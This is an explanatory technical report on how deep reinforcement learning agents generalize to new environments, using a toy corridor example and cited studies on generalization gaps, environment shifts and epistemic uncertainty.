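# Generalization to new environments in deep reinforcement learning: new observations, new dynamics and new tasks

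## Training environments, test environments and the gap between them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. The agent's actions change its surroundings and lead to a numerical reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent so that later actions bring more reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the actions. This method has produced programs that play Go and video games and control robots, and developers also use it to train large language models. An agent usually learns in a limited set of environments, often simulated, and then has to act in others. Generalization to new environments is how well the learned behavior carries over.

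A policy learned in training environments often transfers poorly to test environments. A familiar situation may look different, the same action may have a different effect, or a different outcome may earn the reward.

### The parts of an environment

A corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right, is enough to introduce the vocabulary. The agent starts in cell 3 and moves one cell left or right at a time. If it moves into an end wall, it stays where it is. Entering cell 5 gives a reward of 1, and every other move gives 0. An episode, one run from start to finish, ends when the agent enters cell 5 or after four moves.

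The *state* is whatever affects what happens next, here the agent's cell and the number of moves left. The *actions* are left and right. The *transition function* gives the probability of each next state for a given state and action; in this corridor these are all 0 or 1. The *reward function* assigns the reward, and the *starting distribution* gives the probability of beginning in each state. Together these make up a Markov decision process, or MDP. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

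Many agents receive only an observation of the state, such as a camera picture of the corridor. An *observation function* produces this observation from the state. The problem stays much the same if the picture shows which cell the agent occupies. But if the agent has only a touch sensor that detects a wall beside it, cells 2, 3 and 4 all give the same reading, and the problem becomes a partially observable MDP (POMDP).

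A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action. A memoryless policy uses only the current observation, while a policy with memory can also use what happened earlier in the episode. The *return* is the total reward of an episode. Many algorithms discount later rewards. With a factor of 0.9 per step, for example, a reward on the second move counts for 0.9. The corridor figures below are undiscounted. Always moving right earns a return of 1. A policy that picks left or right by coin toss reaches cell 5 within four moves with probability 3/8, so its expected return is 0.375. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return.

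### Why early tests hid memorization

In most of machine learning, researchers test models on data held out from training, but deep reinforcement learning long lacked this practice. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov et al., 2018) noted that the field's most common benchmarks used the same environments for training and testing. *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Vinyals et al., 2018) attributed this partly to the usual formal setup, in which the agent keeps learning and collecting reward with no separate test stage.

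Such a test cannot distinguish skill from memorization. A program that plays "right, right" with no input gets a perfect score in the corridor. On Atari video games, then the standard benchmark, an algorithm called Brute, which searches for good fixed sequences of actions and ignores the screen, at one time beat the best learning method on 45 of 55 games. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018), in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that a simulator is a finite, deterministic program whose only noise comes from an initial random seed, the number that starts its random generator. With enough data, they argued, an agent sees all the variation this noise can produce, and memorization becomes inevitable.

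Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues measured the effect in grid mazes where an agent collects good objects and avoids bad ones. A seed determined each maze, and the best possible return was always 2.1. They trained agents on 10 to 10,000 mazes and, during training, tested the current network on held-out mazes without letting it learn from them. The table gives their results on the simplest mazes for a dense network and a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters everywhere in the image.

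| Training mazes | Training return, both networks | Test return, dense | Test return, convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | −0.6 | −0.1 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 2.1 |

All eight results look equally good from the training column alone. The same researchers then flipped the sign of each object's reward at random, separately for each training maze, and kept those signs fixed, so there was no rule to learn. With 100 such mazes, the agents still scored 2.0 or 2.1 in training but below zero on test mazes.

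Researchers already tried to guard against memorization by starting test episodes from random positions or by using "sticky actions", where the environment sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of the one it chose. These measures detect memorization by Brute, but Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues found that they do not detect it in a neural network that has memorized its training mazes. The network still scored high on those mazes under both disturbances, even when it scored poorly on new ones, because the disturbances leave the agent in a maze it has memorized.

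In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018), agents trained on a single level of a Zelda-like game scored close to the maximum on that level but often below a random policy on others. Cobbe and colleagues built CoinRun, a platform game with unlimited levels, and found substantial overfitting with fewer than 4,000 training levels and noticeable overfitting even with 16,000. Simple control tasks needed far less variety. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau found that about 10 training seeds were enough for Acrobot, a two-link pendulum. They also found that in Cartpole, the task of balancing a pole on a cart, agents showed no overfitting when they received four numbers describing the cart and pole, but clear overfitting when they received images of them, even though the physics was the same.

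*Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still found a gap between training and test performance in experiments on simulated robots. PPO, a standard training algorithm, kept improving in its one fixed training environment, but its return stayed low in versions with altered mass, friction or gravity.

### Contexts, the zero-shot test and the gap

To separate training from testing, researchers usually describe a collection of environments as a contextual Markov decision process. *Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor, 2015) introduced this framework for problems in which the dynamics and rewards depend on a hidden parameter that stays constant, called the context. Its example is a website whose visitors behave differently depending on their age, location or device.

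Most current work follows the version in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). It treats the context *c* as an extra part of the state that the transition function cannot change during an episode. The context can be a random seed, a label or a list of physical parameters, and the agent may or may not observe it. Each value of *c* gives one ordinary environment, with its own starting states, observations, dynamics and reward. These environments share only the set of actions. Ordinary chance events do not count as context, so a corridor in which the agent sometimes slips is still one environment.

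The experimenter then picks a set of training contexts and a set of test contexts. R(π, train) is the return of policy π averaged over the training contexts, and R(π, test) is the same average over the test contexts. The aim is a high R(π, test) for a policy trained only on the training contexts. This is a zero-shot test because no training takes place in the test environments, although a policy with memory may still adapt within an episode. Recent papers use the same definitions. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026) fixes the context within each episode and allows no gradient updates at test time, and *Before We Adapt* (2026) describes the same convention.

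The generalization gap is the difference between the two averages:

GenGap(π) = R(π, train) − R(π, test)

Suppose the context is the color of the corridor walls. An agent trains with grey and blue walls and reaches the reward every time, so R(π, train) = 1. In tests, it succeeds in 80% of episodes with red walls and 20% with yellow walls. If both colors are equally likely, R(π, test) = 0.5 and the gap is 0.5. The older style of testing used the same environments as training, which makes the gap zero by definition, so it could not show one.

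### Two defects of the gap

A policy that has learned nothing can have a small gap. The coin-tossing policy gets 0.375 whatever the color of the walls, so its gap is zero. Kirk and colleagues raise this objection themselves, and they recommend judging methods first by test return, with the gap as a supplement. The gap can help choose between methods with similar test returns, or help a user who cares most that performance in deployment stays close to performance in training.

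A cheap remedy is to run a random policy on both sets of environments. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, did so on Procgen, a suite of games that generate their levels from seeds. On the game heist, after 25 million steps of training, agents averaged 6.94 on training levels and 3.00 on new ones. Random play scored 3.54 and 3.15. The gap of 3.94 is real, but nothing the agents learned gave them a measurable advantage over chance on new levels, which the gap alone would not reveal. (Random play has a small gap of its own here, because two finite samples of levels are seldom equally easy.)

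Keshari also found that a trained network's score can depend heavily on how its actions are chosen. On new levels of the game Miner, sampling each action from the network's probabilities scored 5.93, while always taking the most probable action scored 0.60, below the 1.17 of random play. A gap between training and test scores therefore means little unless the experimenter uses the same method on both sets of levels and states which one it was.

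The gap can also be large because the test environments are harder. Suppose the training corridor has a dry floor and the test corridor has a slippery one, where each move fails half the time. Always moving right is the best policy on both floors. It earns 1 on the dry floor and 11/16, about 0.69, on the slippery one, where the agent needs at least two successes in four attempts. The gap is 0.31, and no training could have reduced it without making the agent worse on the dry floor. Easier test environments shrink the gap and can hide a real failure to generalize.

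Correcting for difficulty requires a reference policy, trained on or optimal for the test environment, to show what return was attainable there. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained such agents on altered versions of Amidar, an Atari game in which the player traces the lines of a grid while avoiding enemies. Agents trained with random starting positions reached 90% of the score that an agent trained on the unaltered game got in that game. The agent trained on the unaltered game mostly stood still when put in those positions, and difficulty explains little of that failure.

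Their data also show the weakness of the method. A trained reference agent shows that a return is attainable, but not whether a better policy exists. With one to four enemies removed, the reference agent reached only 14% of the ordinary score. Removing enemies is very unlikely to make the game harder to play well, so the agent's training probably went wrong.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, apply the same idea to language models. They train one model on a benchmark's training questions and another on its test questions, score both on the test questions, and express the first model's shortfall as a share of the second's score. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, a small model scored 87.0% after reinforcement learning on the training questions and 88.0% after training on the test questions, a shortfall of about 1%. Because both models face the same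 questions, difficulty affects them alike. Chen and colleagues conclude that the standard split has become too easy to measure generalization, because the same kind of training transferred poorly from easy problems to hard ones.

### Four things a context can change

Kirk and colleagues sort environments by whether the starting states, observations, dynamics or reward change between contexts. A self-driving car may encounter all four kinds of change. A different town changes the car's starting states, weather and daylight change the camera image, the road surface changes how the car responds, and the destination changes what counts as success. In the corridor, we can change these one at a time.

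*Starting states.* The test episodes begin in cell 1. Always moving right still reaches cell 5, in exactly four moves. But an agent that has learned to go from cell 3 to cell 5 has little recent experience of cells 1 and 2, so its network may output anything there.

A test environment can differ from the training environment only in its observations. For example, the walls might change from grey to red while the agent's position, the effect of each move and the location of the reward stay the same. A policy that ignores color will perform just as well, but a network that has learned to choose actions based on grey pixels may fail.

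The dynamics change if the controls are reversed, so that "right" moves the agent left. The policy that always chooses "right" then walks to cell 1 and stays there with a return of 0, which is worse than the average return from choosing moves at random. A policy with memory can do better without further training. It tries "right", observes that it is in cell 2, switches to "left", and reaches cell 5 on its fourth and last move.

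If the reward moves to cell 1, the same policy goes to cell 5 and again gets 0. Unless something in the observation marks the new location, the agent cannot know about the change before it acts. How to interpret a failure therefore depends a good deal on whether a single policy can be best in every training and test environment, a condition called unchanged optimality.

Reversing the controls and moving the reward each lower the return from 1 to 0, so the gap is 1 in both cases. An experimenter can't distinguish the two changes by the score, but can by the agent's path, which finishes at opposite ends of the corridor in the two cases. Many experiments report only the score, and many change several parts of the environment together.

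### Inside and outside the training range

The distance between the test contexts and the training contexts also matters. When a context consists of numbers, testing inside the range seen in training is interpolation and testing outside it is extrapolation. With two or more numbers there is an intermediate case, which Kirk and colleagues illustrate with friction and gravity. Some of their training environments vary friction from 0.5 to 1 with gravity fixed at 1, and the rest vary gravity from 0.5 to 1 with friction fixed at 1. On a graph of friction against gravity, the training contexts form an L.

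A test at friction 0.5 and gravity 1 lies on the L, so it is plain interpolation. At friction 0.5 and gravity 0.5, the agent has seen each value in training but never both together, which is "combinatorial interpolation" in the survey's terms. A test at friction 1.1 and gravity 1.5 is extrapolation because both values are new. A test at friction 0.2 and gravity 0.5 is also extrapolation, although only the friction is new.

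The survey's general definition does not quite fit this example. Under that definition, unseen combinations lie inside the convex hull of the training contexts, the smallest shape without dents that contains them all. For the L, the hull is a triangle that excludes the point at friction 0.5 and gravity 0.5. Testing whether training covered each value separately fits the example and is easier to apply.

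Kirk and colleagues expect interpolation along an ordered quantity to be easiest and extrapolation to be hardest, and they see no reason to expect a standard method to handle entirely unseen values correctly. Varying both friction and gravity during training should help, because it gives the agent evidence that the two are independent. Some contexts, such as the seeds used to generate levels, have no order. An experimenter can vary the number of training levels but cannot say whether a new one lies inside or outside the training range.

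### New states within one environment

An older meaning of "generalization" in reinforcement learning is good behavior in unfamiliar states of a single MDP. Korkmaz (2024), in *A Survey Analyzing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, calls this base generalization and measures it by comparing the returns of two policies in the same MDP after equal amounts of training. The outcome depends heavily on which states the agent explored during training.

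Witty and colleagues divide the states of an environment by how an agent could reach them. On-policy states are those the agent reaches by following its own policy. For the agent that always moves right, these are cells 3, 4 and 5. Off-policy states, such as cells 1 and 2, are those some other policy would reach from the same start. Unreachable states obey the environment's rules, but no policy can reach them from the usual start. In Amidar, the researchers produced an unreachable state by filling in a single line segment before play began. Although this put the agent slightly closer to finishing the level, its reward fell by an order of magnitude.

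They regard this as a new state in an old environment, since the rules and the scoring are the same. The contextual definition counts starting states as part of the environment, which makes this an initial-state shift and places it within the subject of this report. The vocabulary in the literature therefore varies. Witty and colleagues use "interpolation" for off-policy states and "extrapolation" for unreachable ones, and neither term refers to a range of parameters. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau describe tests on new seeds of one simulator as "within-task" generalization, even where each seed brings a new starting position or goal.

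The two problems also call for different remedies. When Witty and colleagues made their Amidar agent take 50 random actions at the start of each training episode, its score nearly doubled, both from positions that human players had reached and from the unreachable states. Exploring more of the training environment was enough to produce this gain. In the corridor, it would give the agent more practice in cells 1 and 2, but no experience of red walls or reversed controls, because the training environment contains neither.

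## What each kind of change does to the best policy

An agent may score badly in a new environment because it chose badly or because no better choice was available. Theorists can tell these cases apart by comparing the agent's return with the best return any policy could have earned. The best possible return depends on which part of the environment changed and on what the agent can find out about the change before its choices become final.

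### One corridor, changed in four ways

We can calculate exact returns in the five-cell corridor after two changes. Both end cells now end the episode, and the number of moves is unlimited, so the state is just the agent's cell, which the agent can see. The agent starts in cell 3. Its return is 0.9 raised to the number of moves it takes to reach the goal, or 0 if it never gets there. With the goal in cell 5, always pressing "right" takes two moves and earns 0.9² = 0.81, the highest possible return.

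Painting the walls a new color leaves "always right" as the best policy, and it still earns 0.81. Starting the agent in cell 2 doesn't change the best policy either, but the agent now needs three moves and earns 0.729.

If half of the corridors have reversed controls and nothing in the observation marks them, a deterministic memoryless policy, which always presses the same button in the same cell, cannot reach the goal in both kinds of corridor. If it presses "right" in cell 3, the agent in a reversed corridor moves to cell 2. If the agent comes back to cell 3, it presses "right" again and returns to cell 2, so it never gets past the middle. A policy that presses "left" in cell 3 has the same problem in ordinary corridors. The best average return for a deterministic memoryless policy is therefore half of 0.81, or 0.405. A policy that tosses a coin at every step sometimes reaches the goal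 in both kinds of corridor, but it earns only 0.340 in each.

A policy with memory does much better, because its first press shows which kind of corridor it is in. It earns 0.81 with normal controls and 0.9⁴ = 0.656 with reversed ones, where it corrects itself and reaches the goal on its fourth move. Its average is 0.733.

Hiding the goal is worse. Suppose the controls are normal but the goal is at the left end in half of the corridors, and the observation again doesn't show which end it is. The agent finds out only by reaching an end, and by then the episode is over, so memory doesn't help and no policy can average more than 0.405. If the observation shows where the goal is, the agent walks to the correct end and earns 0.81 every time.

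| What differs between corridors | Best deterministic memoryless policy | Best policy with memory | Best policy that is told the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall color | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Controls reversed in half | 0.405 | 0.733 | 0.81 |
| Goal at the left end in half | 0.405 | 0.405 | 0.81 |

The last row depends on both ends stopping the episode. If the agent could turn around at an empty end, a policy with memory could try cell 5 and then walk four cells back to cell 1. This would earn 0.9⁶ = 0.531 in the corridors with the goal on the left, and 0.671 on average. Memory helps when the agent can recover from the mistake that reveals which corridor it is in, whether the hidden difference is in the dynamics or the reward.

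### A purely visual change is a change of policy

A new wall color leaves the best return at 0.81, but a trained network may still fail, because it computes its actions from pixels. Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues (2026), in *KAGE-Bench*, a benchmark for visual changes, proved what such a change amounts to. They hold the states, actions, transitions, rewards and starting distribution fixed and call this the latent problem M. A visual setting ξ, such as a wall color or a lighting filter, affects only O_ξ(o | s), the probability that state s produces image o. A memoryless policy π(a | o), which chooses action a from image o, then has a definite probability of choosing each action in each state:

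π_ξ(a | s) = Σ_o π(a | o) · O_ξ(o | s)

This "induced state policy" is the average of the network's action probabilities over all the images that a state can produce. Write J for expected return and M_ξ for the latent problem seen through setting ξ. The theorem is

J(π; M_ξ) = J(π_ξ; M)

In words, running the network on images earns the same expected return as running the induced policy directly on the states.

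The proof starts with a single time step in state s. The environment draws an image, and the policy draws an action based on that image alone. Averaged over images, the policy chooses action a with probability π_ξ(a | s). The next state depends only on s and a, so the image affects the future only through the action. The two processes start from the same distribution, choose actions with the same probabilities in every state, and follow the same transitions. Each sequence of states and actions therefore has the same probability in both. The result holds for the return and for anything else computed from the sequence, such as the distance traveled or whether the agent reached the goal.

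The gap in return between two visual settings is therefore exactly the difference in return between two policies in the same problem. Suppose a network always presses "right" between grey walls, but between red walls its output is no better than a coin toss. Its return drops from 0.81 to 0.340, the same drop that replacing "always right" with coin-tossing would cause in the grey corridor, because the task is equally hard in both.

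The theorem holds only for memoryless policies. If an agent remembers earlier images, its action in state s depends on those images too, so action probabilities for each state can't describe its behavior. A visual change still affects only the agent's choices, but we must then compare two policies that each respond to a whole history.

The theorem also does not guarantee that a good policy remains available. A filter that turns every image white leaves the latent problem unchanged but removes the information the agent may need to solve it.

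### When one policy can be best everywhere

*The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (Irpan and Song, 2019) proposes that benchmarks should have a single policy that is best in all their environments, a requirement it calls unchanged optimality. Image classification meets it automatically, because no picture has both "dog" and "cat" as its correct label. Reinforcement learning often meets it too. For example, the random textures in CoinRun do not change which action is best.

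The principle can fail when the dynamics are hidden. Irpan and Song give the example of simulated robots whose gravity, friction or time step varies. In many of these tasks, the observation contains only the positions and velocities of the joints. Gravity affects acceleration, which the agent cannot infer from velocity at a single moment. Two environments can then produce the same observation but require different actions, so no memoryless policy is optimal in both. Varying the physics has turned the MDP into a partially observable one.

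Some policy still has the best average return, and for some purposes that is enough. But Irpan and Song point out that the best policy for the training set may no longer be the one the experimenter wants. In the corridor with hidden controls, if an agent trains on four corridors and three happen to have normal controls, "always right" averages 0.608 in training but 0.405 in a test population with half of each kind. The gap of about 0.20 is due entirely to chance in which corridors were sampled for training.

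Methods that fit one MDP to all the training data have a related problem. *Provable Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studies learning from a fixed set of recorded episodes. It proves that if the records do not identify which environment each episode came from, the pooled data are indistinguishable from data from a single "average MDP". In a pool of equal amounts of data from normal and reversed corridors, "right" appears to move the agent right half the time and left half the time. Both buttons then seem to have the same effect, and every policy appears to have a value of 0.340. In the average MDP, the direction is random on every move, but in the actual corridors it stays fixed for the whole episode. There, "always right" averages 0.405 and a policy with memory averages 0.733.

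The distortion can reverse the ranking of actions. Wang and colleagues give an example with two environments, one state and three actions, where the data come from agents that are nearly optimal in their own environment. In the pooled data, two actions always earn a reward of 1 and the third always earns 0. But across both environments, a policy that takes only the first two actions averages 0, while always taking the third averages 0.5. The first two actions look better in the data because the agents took each one only where it was rewarded.

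Irpan and Song describe several fixes that give the policy the information it needs to predict the best action. The simplest is to add the context to the observation, which restores 0.81 in every corridor in the table. *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also argues for explicit context, because it lets the agent learn to act optimally in each environment and not only in the average one. The context is often unavailable at test time. One solution is to train the policy with the true physical parameters and fit a second model to estimate them from recent states and actions.

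Another repair is to give the agent memory. A recurrent network, which carries information from step to step, can estimate the context itself. *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics* (2025) explains that the agent only needs to keep a belief, the probability of each context given what has happened so far, rather than the full history. In the corridor, the probability that the controls are reversed starts at one half and becomes 0 or 1 after a single press.

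Even with memory, the same policy is not optimal in both corridors, because the agent has to make its first move before it knows which kind of corridor it is in. This policy earns 0.656 in reversed corridors, where an informed policy earns 0.81. The method in *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics* avoids this loss by giving the agent a short record of exploration in the test environment beforehand. In the corridor example, one free press would be enough for the agent to earn 0.81 in either corridor.

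Adaptation goes further and changes the network's weights using experience from the new environment, so the test is no longer zero-shot as defined earlier. The principle then becomes that there should be a starting network that can adapt quickly to every environment. Irpan and Song add that each repair changes the set of policies an agent can represent, which makes results from different repairs hard to compare.

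### What the measured gap contains

These calculations make it possible to split the generalization gap into parts. Let R*(train) and R*(test) be the best attainable average returns in the training and test environments. The shortfall of a policy is the amount by which it misses the best return:

L(π, train) = R*(train) − R(π, train)

L(π, test) = R*(test) − R(π, test)

Rearranging both lines and subtracting one from the other gives

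GenGap(π) = L(π, test) − L(π, train) + [R*(train) − R*(test)]

The measured gap is thus the shortfall in testing, minus the shortfall in training, plus the difference between the best attainable returns.

Suppose the test corridor has a sticky floor on which each move takes two presses, and each press counts as a step. "Always right" needs four presses and earns 0.656, so the gap is 0.81 − 0.656 = 0.154. As on the slippery floor, both shortfalls are zero, so the whole gap comes from the difference between the best returns.

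An agent with memory could instead train with normal controls and be tested with reversed ones. If it begins with "right" and then corrects itself, it also earns 0.656 in the test, and its gap is also 0.154. But a reference policy trained with reversed controls would earn 0.81 in that test. The training returns, test returns and gaps are the same in both experiments, so a reference policy is needed to see that this agent fell short of the attainable return.

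Swapping the training and test environments can hide a failure. For example, an agent trains on the sticky floor and earns the best possible return there, 0.656. On the ordinary floor, it wastes two moves going back and forth and earns 0.656 again. The gap between its training and test returns is zero, although it earned 0.154 less than the best possible return on the ordinary floor.

The measured loss also depends on the choice of reference policy. The agent with memory scores 0.656 with reversed controls, a loss of 0.154, because it makes its first move before it has any evidence about the controls. Beginning with "left" would only shift that loss to the corridors with normal controls. A reference policy trained only with reversed controls avoids the loss. If the experimenter also trains a policy with memory on both kinds of corridor, without labels, this second reference incurs it. The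 difference between the two references measures the loss from having to discover the controls, which no zero-shot method could have avoided.

Papers sometimes use the word "gap" for different quantities. Wang and colleagues use "zero-shot generalization gap" to mean the average return of the best policy minus that of the learned policy over the same environments. This is a test shortfall in the notation above and does not include the training return.

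### How much a change in dynamics can cost

For small changes, there is a general limit on the loss. The simulation lemma compares the return of one policy in two MDPs that have the same states and actions. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it for rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor γ. Let ε_R be the largest difference in expected reward in any state. Let ε_T be the largest difference between next-state distributions, found by adding up the absolute differences in probability over all next states. If V and V̂ are the policy's expected returns from the same state in the two MDPs, then

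|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R / (1 − γ) + γ ε_T / (2(1 − γ)²)

1/(1 − γ) is the discounted total of a reward of 1 at every step, and so the largest possible return. A reward difference of ε_R at every step adds up to the first term. The second term arises because the changed dynamics can send the agent to a different state with probability ε_T/2 at each step, and each diversion can reduce later reward by up to 1/(1 − γ). Summing over the steps contributes another factor of 1/(1 − γ), which is why it is squared. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) concludes from this that errors in a learned model's dynamics are more serious than errors in its rewards.

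Lobel and Parr show that the standard bound is often far too pessimistic, because it counts the same diversion again and again. Once the agent is in the wrong place, it can't be diverted out of the right one. After t steps, the two distributions over states still overlap by at least (1 − ε_T/2)^t, and keeping track of this overlap gives a tighter bound:

|V − V̂| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R) / (1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2))

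Suppose the rewards are equal and the dynamics misdirect 5% of moves, so that ε_T = 0.1. With γ = 0.9, the largest possible return is 10, the old bound on the loss is 4.5 and the new one is 3.1. With γ = 0.99, the largest possible return is 100, the new bound is about 83 and the old one is 495, which is uninformative because the loss cannot exceed 100. No better bound exists without further assumptions, because Lobel and Parr construct a pair of MDPs that reaches the new bound exactly. The agent receives a reward of 1 at every step in one MDP, while in the other it moves with probability ε_T/2 per step into a state where it receives no further reward.

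They also use this bound to show that a policy that is optimal in the training environment falls short of the test environment's best policy by at most twice the bound. Moving the test environment's best policy to the training environment lowers its return by at most the bound. The trained policy does at least as well there, and moving it to the test environment lowers its return by at most the bound again.

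A typical loss can be far smaller than the worst case. If 5% of moves in the corridor fail and leave the agent where it is, ε_T is again 0.1, but the return of "always right" falls only from 0.810 to 0.802, because the agent can try again on the next step. Reversing the controls gives ε_T = 2, the largest possible value, because the same action never leads to the same cell as before, and the bound then allows almost any loss. Moving the goal to the other end changes a reward by 1, and the bound then allows any loss.

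For a new wall color, ε_R and ε_T are both zero, so the bound is zero too, yet a network that takes pixels as input may fail completely. The lemma doesn't cover this failure because it assumes that the policy takes the same actions in the same states in both environments, and by the theorem of Cherepanov and colleagues, a visual change alters those actions.

### Learning from a limited set of environments

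Even when a single policy is optimal in every environment, an agent can fail to find it from limited experience. Irpan and Song note that a policy can achieve the best possible return in training without doing so in testing.

The simplest change is a new starting state. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2023), in *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that from any state reachable in training, the agent can only get to other reachable states. A policy that acts optimally in all reachable states is therefore optimal in any test that starts in one. Ordinary training does not aim for this, since a policy needs to be good only in the states it visits. In a small four-room environment, agents that explored longer acted optimally in a larger share of the reachable states and scored better from new starting points, although training returns hardly differed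 between agents.

Strictly, such an agent need not generalize at all. As Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Explore-Go*, a policy that had memorized the right action for every reachable state would pass. They study states that the agent cannot reach in training, such as those with a new background color. They use a cross-shaped world with the goal in the center and four training tasks, each with its own background color and starting point. Along the best paths, the color predicts the correct move perfectly, so a network can succeed by using the color alone. Agents that mostly saw those paths failed with new colors, but agents that began each episode by exploring saw each color with many correct moves and generalized to new colors. Exploring the training environments can therefore help with a visual change, even without showing the agent a new color, because it breaks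 a false connection between color and action.

*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) gives a more general account of what limited training does, using the example of a robot zookeeper that must find the otters in a new zoo. The robot can look through the habitat windows, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map that shows the location exactly. It can learn to read every map in the training zoos perfectly, so reading the map is the best policy in each one. In a new zoo, it may misread the map. If it reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, looking through the windows is better, although that was not the best policy in any training zoo.

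The map contains everything the robot needs, so the problem is fully observed, and one policy (reading the map correctly) is optimal in every zoo. But if the robot does not know how to interpret an unfamiliar map, it must decide much as if it had no map. The same can happen in the corridor if the wall color indicates the goal and the agent has learned only that grey means right and blue means left. When it enters a yellow corridor with no evidence about what yellow means, it faces the same problem as in the corridor with the hidden goal, where it cannot expect more than 0.405.

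Ghosh and colleagues formalize this as the *epistemic POMDP*, where "epistemic" refers to uncertainty that comes from limited knowledge. The designer starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each MDP that might be the true environment. Updating the prior on the training data D gives a posterior, P(M | D). Each episode of the epistemic POMDP takes place in one MDP drawn from this posterior, and the agent sees the state but not which MDP was drawn. If the prior is right, a policy's expected return in this POMDP equals its expected return in testing, because both are averages over the same posterior. The best policy for the POMDP is therefore also the best policy for the test.

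That policy usually needs memory. In an image-guessing game, for example, the agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and guesses its label. It gets a reward of -1 for each wrong guess, and keeps guessing at the same picture until it is right or has made 20 guesses. Suppose three labels for a new picture have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, given the evidence.

- With memory, the best policy tries the labels in order of probability. It makes 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5 wrong guesses on average.
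- Repeating the most likely label forever costs nothing in 60% of cases and 20 in the other 40%, an average of 8.
- Without memory, the best policy guesses at random. A label that it picks with probability q takes 1/q − 1 wrong guesses on average, ignoring the limit of 20. The total cost is lowest when q is proportional to the square root of the label's probability, and it comes to about 1.7 wrong guesses.

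Standard training produces the policy that repeats its guess, because the agent knows the label of every training picture and always giving that label is optimal there. Ghosh and colleagues trained an agent on 10,000 pictures with DQN, a common algorithm that estimates the value of each action. They compared it with a variant that guessed at random after a first mistake and another that ruled out each wrong label it tried. All three performed equally well in training, but the DQN agent did worst on new pictures.

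A policy can be optimal in nearly every plausible environment and still be a bad choice. Suppose there is a 99% chance that pressing a button gives a reward of 1 and a 1% chance that it gives a reward of -199, while not pressing gives 0. Always pressing is optimal with 99% probability, but its average reward is -1 per step, compared with -0.5 for pressing at random half the time. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that the best policy for the test can consist of actions that are not optimal in any of the plausible environments, in which case combining the optimal policies for each environment cannot produce it.

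The right amount of randomness depends on how uncertain the agent is, so adding a fixed amount, as many training algorithms do, is not enough. The agent should act decisively in a maze like those from training, but in an unfamiliar one it may need to wander until it finds the exit.

Computing the epistemic POMDP exactly is rarely feasible, so Ghosh and colleagues approximated it by training four policies on overlapping random samples of the training levels, with a penalty for disagreement between each policy and a combination of all four. With 200 training levels from Procgen, this method beat standard PPO on new levels in three of four games and matched it in the fourth. With only 50 levels of Maze, PPO's return on new levels fell during training to below that of the untrained network, while the new method avoided this decline. Ghosh and colleagues describe four policies as a crude approximation,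 so these results support the approach more than they test the theory.

Two 2025 papers still use this idea. *Reflect-then-Plan* applies it to learning from recorded data, where gaps in the data leave the agent uncertain about the dynamics. *Beyond Markovian* applies it to language-model reasoning and includes a toy task in which a small network must produce a rewarded sequence of three tokens. The prompts were 0 or 1 in training and 2 in testing. With standard training, the network memorized the training solutions and failed on the new prompt. Maintaining several hypotheses about the reward during training raised accuracy in both training and testing. This worked best when the hypotheses were all plausible and varied enough to cover the test.

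*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) separates uncertainty that comes from limited training data from uncertainty that is part of the task. The agent in the yellow corridor is uncertain only because it has seen too few colors. When half of all corridors have hidden reversed controls, no amount of training removes the uncertainty. An experimenter can often tell the two apart by adding training environments, because only the uncertainty from limited data shrinks.

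### How many environments are enough

Wang and colleagues give a rate at which more environments help. For one of their two algorithms, the test shortfall is at most of the order of

√(log N / n) + (average uncertainty due to gaps in the data)

Here n is the number of training environments, and N measures how many meaningfully different policies the agent can choose from. Quadrupling the number of environments halves the first term. The second term depends on how well the recorded episodes cover the actions of the best policy, so adding environments whose episodes cover those actions equally poorly does not reduce it. Both algorithms are designed to be pessimistic about actions that the data cover poorly.

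The guarantee compares the learned policy with the memoryless policy that has the best average return. In the corridor with the hidden goal, that policy misses the goal in half of its episodes, so an agent could do the same and have no shortfall. Wang and colleagues chose this weaker standard because Ye and colleagues showed in 2023 that, for some families of environments, no zero-shot method can find the optimal policy for each environment separately.

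Malik, Li and Ravikumar (2021) showed in *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?* that learning is not necessarily easy even when the environments are very similar. They consider episodes of H steps with a total reward of at most 1. But if the environments' rewards and transitions differ by much less than 1/H per step, a version of the simulation lemma for this case implies that they are practically interchangeable, so the agent can solve one and use the same policy in the rest.

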